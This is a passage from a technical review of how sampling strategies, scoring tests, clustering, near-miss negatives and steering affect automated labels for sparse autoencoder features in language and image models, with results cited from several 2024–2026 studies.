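This weighting is correct for the whole corpus, but it makes the test nearly useless. For a feature that fires on one token in 1,000, the ten random passages carry more than 99% of the total weight, and the feature usually fires on none of them. Claude could do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and even a few false positives would badly lower a score. Many features' scores fell close to zero. A researcher can avoid this by reporting two figures, the share of activations that fit the label, calculated with Σ W_h·p_h, and how often the scorer wrongly expects the feature to fire on other text.

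Sampling every interval also didn't stop trivial features from scoring well. On the unweighted test, features from the network with shuffled weights had a higher median score than features from the real network, the opposite of what the human rater found. Many of the shuffled network's features responded to a single token, which made them easy for Claude to predict.

### Do explainers write better labels?

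Paulo and colleagues compared top, random and quantile sampling on more than 500 features. They tested every label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that didn't. Labels written from the top examples scored lower on average, whether the scorer judged whole passages or highlighted tokens. Random and quantile sampling gave very similar scores, which makes sense because the two rules select similar examples. In the invented mixture, each rule would select about one skiing passage.

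Labels from the top examples lost the most accuracy as activation fell, but scorers using them were better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the feature. You would expect this from narrower labels. A scorer looking for "alpine ski resorts" will wrongly accept fewer random passages than one looking for "travel and leisure", but it will also miss more weak activations.

Sampling examples from the whole range can make labels too broad instead of too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels sometimes fitted the strongest examples less well, and could be too broad to capture anything meaningful. Their usual method, which shows the explainer examples from different quantiles, produced one label that covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts. It scored 0.68 on whole passages and 0.56 on highlighted tokens, where guessing would give about 0.5. Another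 label, about feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence, scored 0.95 and 0.88. The vague label describes a feature from the model's first layer, where there may have been no better description, so the sampling didn't necessarily cause the vagueness.

An earlier comparison by EleutherAI used an autoencoder for GPT-2 and included some intermediate sampling rules, such as drawing 20 or 40 examples from the top 200, or combining 20 from the top 200 with 20 from the whole range. Labels based on the top examples alone again did worse than labels based on examples from the whole range.

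EleutherAI also notes that scores should rise when the explainer's examples come from the same distribution as the test passages, which makes both results less surprising. A test that takes equal numbers from each decile will favour a label written from random or quantile samples, just as a test on the top examples favours a label written from those. Paulo and colleagues say that the advantage of broader sampling would not have appeared if they had scored only the most activating examples. The comparison therefore depends on the decision to count every activation equally. That makes sense for someone who sees the feature fire and wants to know what it probably means, but less so for someone who plans to steer with it.

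Neither comparison included equal-width intervals or sampling in proportion to activation. These two rules show both parts of the invented mixture most reliably, so comparing them directly with the others would be useful.

### Contrast and intervention in image models

Examples that barely activate a feature can also improve an explanation. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured this for autoencoder features in two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They used two collections of bird photographs, one of cars, and the general collection ImageNet. For each model and collection, they selected 1,000 features and five pairs of test images per feature. The images in a pair looked similar overall, but one activated the feature at most 15% as strongly as the other. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, some evidence about the feature and asked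 it to choose which image in each pair activated the feature more.

One kind of evidence was the feature's top images, with the activating regions marked. Another was the images that activated it least. The third was a set of reconstructions, which show what happens when the feature's activation changes. To make these, the researchers raised or lowered the activation inside the image model, then used another network to turn the altered activity back into a picture. These are some of the results for DINOv3:

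| Evidence shown | Correct on bird photographs (NABirds) | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top and lowest-activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding the lowest-activating images improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and collection, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding reconstructions as well improved it further in seven of the eight, but by less than two points each time. The reconstructions also added pictures but helped less, so the number of pictures alone can't explain the improvement from the lowest-activating images.

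The reconstructions may still help when two properties usually appear together. In one example, the highest- and lowest-activating images suggested a feature for pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail became whiter, which suggested that the feature represented colour. But when they fed edited pictures back into the image model, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

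This study supports showing an explainer what a feature ignores. It doesn't show whether examples from the middle of the range would help, because it used the lowest-activating images as a contrast to the top ones and didn't sample the activations in between. The test used a similar contrast, with a strong activation and a much weaker one in every pair, so a feature could respond to dogs at middling activations without affecting the result much.

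Some of the benefit also disappears when the explainer has to write a label. In a smaller run with 200 features, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote one sentence from each set of evidence and then used only that sentence to choose between the test images. Adding the lowest-activating images raised accuracy from 62.9% to 67.3%, but adding reconstructions as well left it at 67.1%. When the model looked at the evidence directly, the reconstructions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. A longer label, or one that listed several concepts separately, might be more accurate.

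### Two recent examples

Researchers now often combine top examples with weaker ones, but there is no standard way to do it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their explainers up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the activations. In the invented mixture, about 11 of those 30 passages would be about skiing. Using both kinds of sample ensures that the explainer gets examples of the strong concept and of whatever else activates the feature.

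They tested the labels on separate articles, using up to 50 activating examples from across the quartiles and 50 random examples that didn't activate the feature. In a harder test, the non-activating examples came from places where a similar feature fired. The score is the chance that the scorer ranks an activating example above a non-activating one. In one run, Qwen2.5-32B wrote the labels and Mistral-Small-24B tested them. For randomly chosen features in ordinary autoencoders for eight language models, average scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on the random examples and 0.64 to 0.71 on the harder ones. So even labels written from the whole range often fail to distinguish a feature from similar features.

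Kurochkin and colleagues instead draw 16 examples from above the median activation. This leaves out the weakest half, where many activations may be noise, but an activation above the median can still be weak. In the invented mixture, the median is about 0.75 and the maximum is 12.5. On average, only one or two of the 16 examples would be about skiing, and 18% of the time none would be.

A more serious limitation is that the activating passages in their test also come from above the median, so a label could be wrong about the entire lower half of a feature's activations without lowering its score. The test therefore can't show whether sampling weaker examples for the explainer improves the label in that range.

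### What it costs

The extra examples make prompts longer but add little to the cost. EleutherAI's labeling prompts averaged about 960 tokens. At July 2024 prices, labeling a million features cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since instructions take up much of the prompt, showing twice as many examples would have added less than $100 to the GPT-4o mini cost.

Testing a label costs far more than writing one. Judging five passages per feature with GPT-4o mini cost $125 per million features. A test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages needs 40 times as many judgements, and so would cost about $5,000 per million features. Predicting an activation for every token cost about 38 times as much as judging whole passages. Anyone with a limited budget could test a random sample of features across the whole activation range and use the results to estimate how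 reliable the other labels are.

Kurochkin and colleagues give an example of the passages they show an explainer for one feature. The feature's activation reaches 29 on "said in a statement" and about 15 on "said in an email". In weaker examples, it fires at about 4 on "told" and at 3.5 on "Speaking", in a phrase about a radio interview. The strongest passages alone would suggest the label "said in a statement", but the weaker ones show that the feature responds more generally to reports of what someone said.

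The explainer was given the weaker passages, but it labelled the feature "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Speech attribution is right, but the rest is so broad that it could describe almost any news article. The label still scored 0.84 on whole passages and 0.76 on highlighted tokens, so its vagueness hardly lowered its scores. Harder non-activating passages, such as news text with plenty of prepositions but no one quoted, would probably have lowered them more.

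Very weak activations are also a problem because many may be noise. In the invented mixture, 68% of activations are below 1.25, so about 14 of 20 quantile samples would come from that range, compared with only two under interval sampling. If those activations have no common theme, the explainer would see mostly irrelevant text with quantile sampling. These samples would also lower the score of an otherwise accurate label, since no description could predict them. EleutherAI found weak activations harder to score, especially in autoencoders with smaller dictionaries.

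A minimum activation would remove much of this noise, but a researcher has to choose the cut-off. In the invented mixture, a cut-off of 2 would remove about 8,200 of the 10,000 activations and almost none of those for skiing. With a real feature, the same cut-off might remove a second concept too. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test could help researchers choose, because it doesn't need a label. If scorers do no better than chance on the lowest deciles, researchers have some reason to leave those deciles out when writing the label. The activations below the cut-off should still count when researchers test the label, or at least when they report the share of activations it covers.

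## What sampling across the range leaves unsolved

An explainer that sees examples from every activation band may learn that a feature fires on both snow and dogs, but it is usually told to write one short description. It then has to leave something out or write a phrase like "outdoor scenes", which covers both but does little to predict when the feature fires. The examples also all activate the feature, usually come from one corpus, and don't show how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers have proposed methods for each of these problems, but most of these methods depend on which examples they start from.

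### One description per group

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group a feature's examples by content and describe each group separately. Their method has three steps:

1. They run 512-token excerpts of web text through the model and take 1,000 spread evenly across the top 1% by average activation.
2. A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to sort the excerpts into five groups.
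3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens marked, and describes what they share.

PRISM gives every feature five descriptions, which should be nearly the same if the feature has only one meaning. For one neuron, almost all of them mention units of time. OpenAI had listed another neuron, in GPT-2 XL, as possibly monosemantic, but its PRISM descriptions cover quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

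To test a description, Gemini wrote ten texts to match it. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a random control text does, so a useless description gets about 0.5. The researchers tested about 60 features per model. For GPT-2 XL, they compared PRISM with the GPT-4 labels from OpenAI's 2023 experiment. For the other models, they compared it with a method that takes into account the feature's effect on the model's output.

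| Features tested | Best of five PRISM descriptions | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is less impressive than it looks, because PRISM's score is the best of five descriptions, while the older method has only one. When the researchers gave neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. Luck explains much of that score, since with only ten texts per description, the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61.

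The best PRISM description is still clearly better than that control. But the best of five averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, so the other four average only 0.60. The same calculation for the mismatched descriptions gives 0.49. This is some evidence that more than one of the five descriptions fits a typical GPT-2 XL neuron, but most of the improvement comes from one good description.

PRISM had no advantage on autoencoder features. This may be partly because the test averages activation over a whole text. A feature that rarely fires can be inactive on both texts in a comparison, and the published formula counts that tie as a failure.

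PRISM also doesn't solve the problem of weak activations, because it starts from the top 1%. In the invented mixture, about 99 of the 100 strongest activations come from text about skiing, so the five groups would be five kinds of skiing text. Kopf and colleagues tried other parts of the range on GPT-2 XL. The best descriptions from the top quarter of excerpts scored 0.85, and those from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, close to the 0.65 for mismatched descriptions.

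However, an accurate description of weak examples can't score well on this test. Texts that perfectly matched the bottom quarter would activate the neuron less than most control texts, so the description would score about 0.13. Researchers could run PRISM on examples from every band, but they would then have to check whether each description predicts activations in its own band.

Computing time is another obstacle. Kopf and colleagues needed about nine minutes per feature on one high-end GPU, so a million features would take about 17 years at that rate.

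### One description per band

The alternative is to describe each part of the activation range separately. For the invented feature, the label could be "skiing above 6, assorted text below 4, and a mixture in between". Readers would then know that an activation of 9 almost certainly means skiing, but that a 2 may not.

This requires stratified sampling, because each band needs its own examples. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* labels image neurons this way. The method works well if the concepts occupy different parts of the range, as snow and dogs do. If they overlap completely, every band contains the same mixture, and grouping the examples by subject is more useful.

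Researchers can combine the two approaches by sampling every activation band, grouping the examples by subject, and reporting how strongly each subject activates the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also replaces the single-sentence explanation with a structured description made of separate components. It refines this description in repeated steps and reports that both the structure and the refinement improve quality.

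### Where the feature stays silent

Activating examples can't show where a concept is present but the feature doesn't fire. Tian and colleagues measured a feature's sensitivity by asking a language model to write new texts similar to the feature's activating examples, then counting how many of the new texts activated the feature.

They deliberately left out a description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. If a text written from a description fails to activate the feature, either the description or the feature could be at fault. Modelling the text directly on the examples rules out the description.

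The human check mentioned earlier suggests that poor imitations don't explain most of the failures, although it was small and the judges included at least one of the paper's authors. Without knowing each text's source, the judges rated 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating texts, and 16 texts written for other features. They rated only one of the failed texts as unrelated to the feature's examples, but all 16 texts for other features as unrelated or only weakly related.

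Tian and colleagues found eight features that scored above 0.9 on an automated interpretability test but fired on none of their ten new texts. For three of these, the fault may lie in the new texts, which began with the words that should have activated the feature and so gave it no earlier context. Ten texts are also too few to prove that a feature never fires on such material. A feature that fires on a quarter of such texts would still fire on none of the ten about 6% of the time.

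Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire. It appeared in all seven autoencoder designs they tested, including one meant to avoid the problems of large autoencoders.

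The decline also appeared with stricter and looser cut-offs, but its exact size is less certain because the filtering mentioned earlier removed 51% of features from the smaller autoencoders and 79% from the largest.

Wider autoencoders tend to have more interpretable features, but those features also fail to activate on more of the text that fits their apparent meaning. A person reading activating examples will notice the benefit but not the misses, so a large dictionary is riskier than it looks from its examples.

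Measuring sensitivity doesn't replace stratified sampling either. Tian and colleagues gave the language model 15 examples: the ten strongest and five drawn in proportion to activation. For the invented feature, 11 or 12 of 15 examples chosen this way would be about skiing, so the new texts would mainly test its sensitivity to skiing. Testing its other meanings would require more examples from the lower bands. The measure also counts any activation as a success, so it doesn't show whether a skiing text activates the feature at 9 or at 0.5.

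### Near-miss negatives

A near-miss negative is a text that closely resembles a feature's examples but doesn't activate the feature. It is a much harder test of a label than random text, especially when the label is too broad.

The earlier feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" was mislabelled "the word stop". If one random passage in 200 contains "stop", a test with 100 random non-activating passages will usually include at most one that contains it. The scorer will accept all the activating passages and reject nearly all the others, for a score of about 0.998. If the 100 non-activating passages instead all contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "the bus stop", the scorer will wrongly accept every one, and the score will be 0.5.

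One of several ways to find near misses, proposed by EleutherAI, is to use text that activates a feature with a similar direction. Similar features can fire on the same text, so researchers have to check that the feature being tested doesn't fire. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this overlap in 2024 and treated its results as preliminary. Delisle and Tan later used the same idea in the harder test described earlier, where their labels scored lower than on random negatives.

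Ma and colleagues instead look for non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones. They report that existing explanations tend to be too broad and that these sentences expose the problem more effectively.

Another approach is to construct the near misses. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that seem to represent reasoning by inserting tokens into text and using a language model to help find counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a recipe made such a feature fire, for example, the label "reasoning" would overstate what the feature represents. Their theoretical analysis suggests that an autoencoder may favour simple cues that accompany reasoning over the more varied activity of reasoning itself.

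A label may score low on near misses because it is too broad, in which case a narrower label, such as "stop after a negative", would fix the problem. The score may also be low because the feature misses some cases for no reason that anyone can state, as the "days of the week" neuron missed "Thursday", and rewording the label would not make such a feature reliable.

The scorer can also make mistakes. EleutherAI found that its scorer, Llama 3 70B, was very bad at recognising when the wrong tokens in a passage were highlighted, even though those tokens were chosen at random. Newer models may do better, but subtler negatives are also harder to judge. Researchers should therefore report near-miss scores separately from scores on random text, because scores on random text better reflect how often a label would be wrong in ordinary use.

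Near misses replace the random passages in a test, but the activating passages still have to come from every band of activation strength. If the feature doesn't activate on cross-country skiing, near misses can show that "skiing" is too broad, but they can't reveal the 9,500 activations that have nothing to do with skiing.

### A second corpus and a second training run

Stratified sampling covers every activation strength that occurs in a corpus, but the BERT experiment showed that a different corpus can produce a different label. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions also depend on the corpus, and that their method may miss patterns that are rare or absent in it.

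Researchers can check whether a corpus left out some of what a feature responds to by repeating the sampling on a second, quite different corpus. They should keep the same activation boundaries, because recalculating quantiles could put an activation of 3 in the top band for one corpus and the middle band for the other. They can then test the old label on new examples from each band. The examples where it fails show what the first corpus left out.

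A second corpus also shows which figures depend on the choice of text. Suppose a collection of travel writing mentions skiing 20 times as often as the invented corpus but is otherwise the same. Skiing would then account for 51% of the feature's activations instead of 5%, and its share of activations between 4 and 6 would rise from 23% to 85%.

The feature responds to skiing exactly as before, with an average activation of 8. But the label "mostly assorted text" for the band of activations from 4 to 6 would now be wrong. Reporting each concept's average activation alongside its share of the activations in each corpus would help, because the average is more likely to carry over from one corpus to another.

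Sampling examples from a new corpus doesn't show whether a different autoencoder would have learned the same feature. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on each model, changing only the random aspects of training. They ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each one was removed. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

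They trace this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the model's activity, which each autoencoder rebuilds from a different set of features. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top-50 features with a match to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Without this correction, a label could fit every activation of an important feature, and the feature could still be missing from the next training run.

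### What the feature does

Activating examples show what comes before a feature activates, but not how the activation affects the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on unrelated function words and punctuation marks but makes the model more likely to predict "she" and "her". Reading more examples, at any activation strength, would probably not reveal this effect.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, try to describe features from their effects. In models that combine an image encoder with a language model, they give the encoder a plain white image and add a multiple of one feature's direction to the encoder's activity at every position. They then tell the language model that the image highlights a visual element and ask it to describe that element in one sentence. If the direction represents tree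 branches, the language model should describe branches.

The researchers compared these labels with labels from each feature's five strongest images, and with a hybrid method that steers the encoder while it processes those five images. To test a label, an image generator produced pictures that matched it. The score is the chance that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph. These are the results when the strongest images carried a heatmap showing where the feature fired:

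| Evidence for the label | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Five strongest images | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Steering alone did worse than the strongest images, but using both together worked best. The labels from steering do contain information about the features, because in a control with 1,000 features, steering with the right directions scored 0.69, compared with 0.44 for random directions.

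Steering helps most when the strongest images share something that the feature doesn't respond to. One feature's strongest images led the model to describe a bird on a branch, while steering led it to describe branches with berries. Among the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the activating parts of images, 125 in each model got a label about an animal from the heatmap images and a label about a background from steering.

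That number can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is, because the researchers selected the features for disagreement. Another remedy besides steering is to hide the parts of each image that didn't activate the feature, which cut the number of features with the mistake from 125 to 23 in Gemma and 19 in InternVL3. The hybrid method with heatmaps still made the mistake for 116 or 117 features, so adding steering did little to correct a misleading set of images.

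Steering has its own errors. When shown the blank image without steering, the largest Gemma model described a bird in flight, while two smaller ones correctly said the image was blank. The largest model still wrote the best steering labels overall.

Ferrando and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest images generally scored higher when they resembled the steering labels. Such agreement is stronger evidence for a label than agreement between two explainers who read the same top examples, because the two labels are based on different evidence.

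Steering removes the need for example images when writing a label, but it doesn't show what weak activations mean. The researchers chose a steering strength using 500 validation features, and the steering-grid study found that a direction's effect can change with strength. Two of their other measures used only the five strongest test images for each feature, so a label could score well on them and still be wrong about the middle of the range. Checking for this error would still require images from every activation band. Features whose steering labels don't match their strongest images would be a good place to start.
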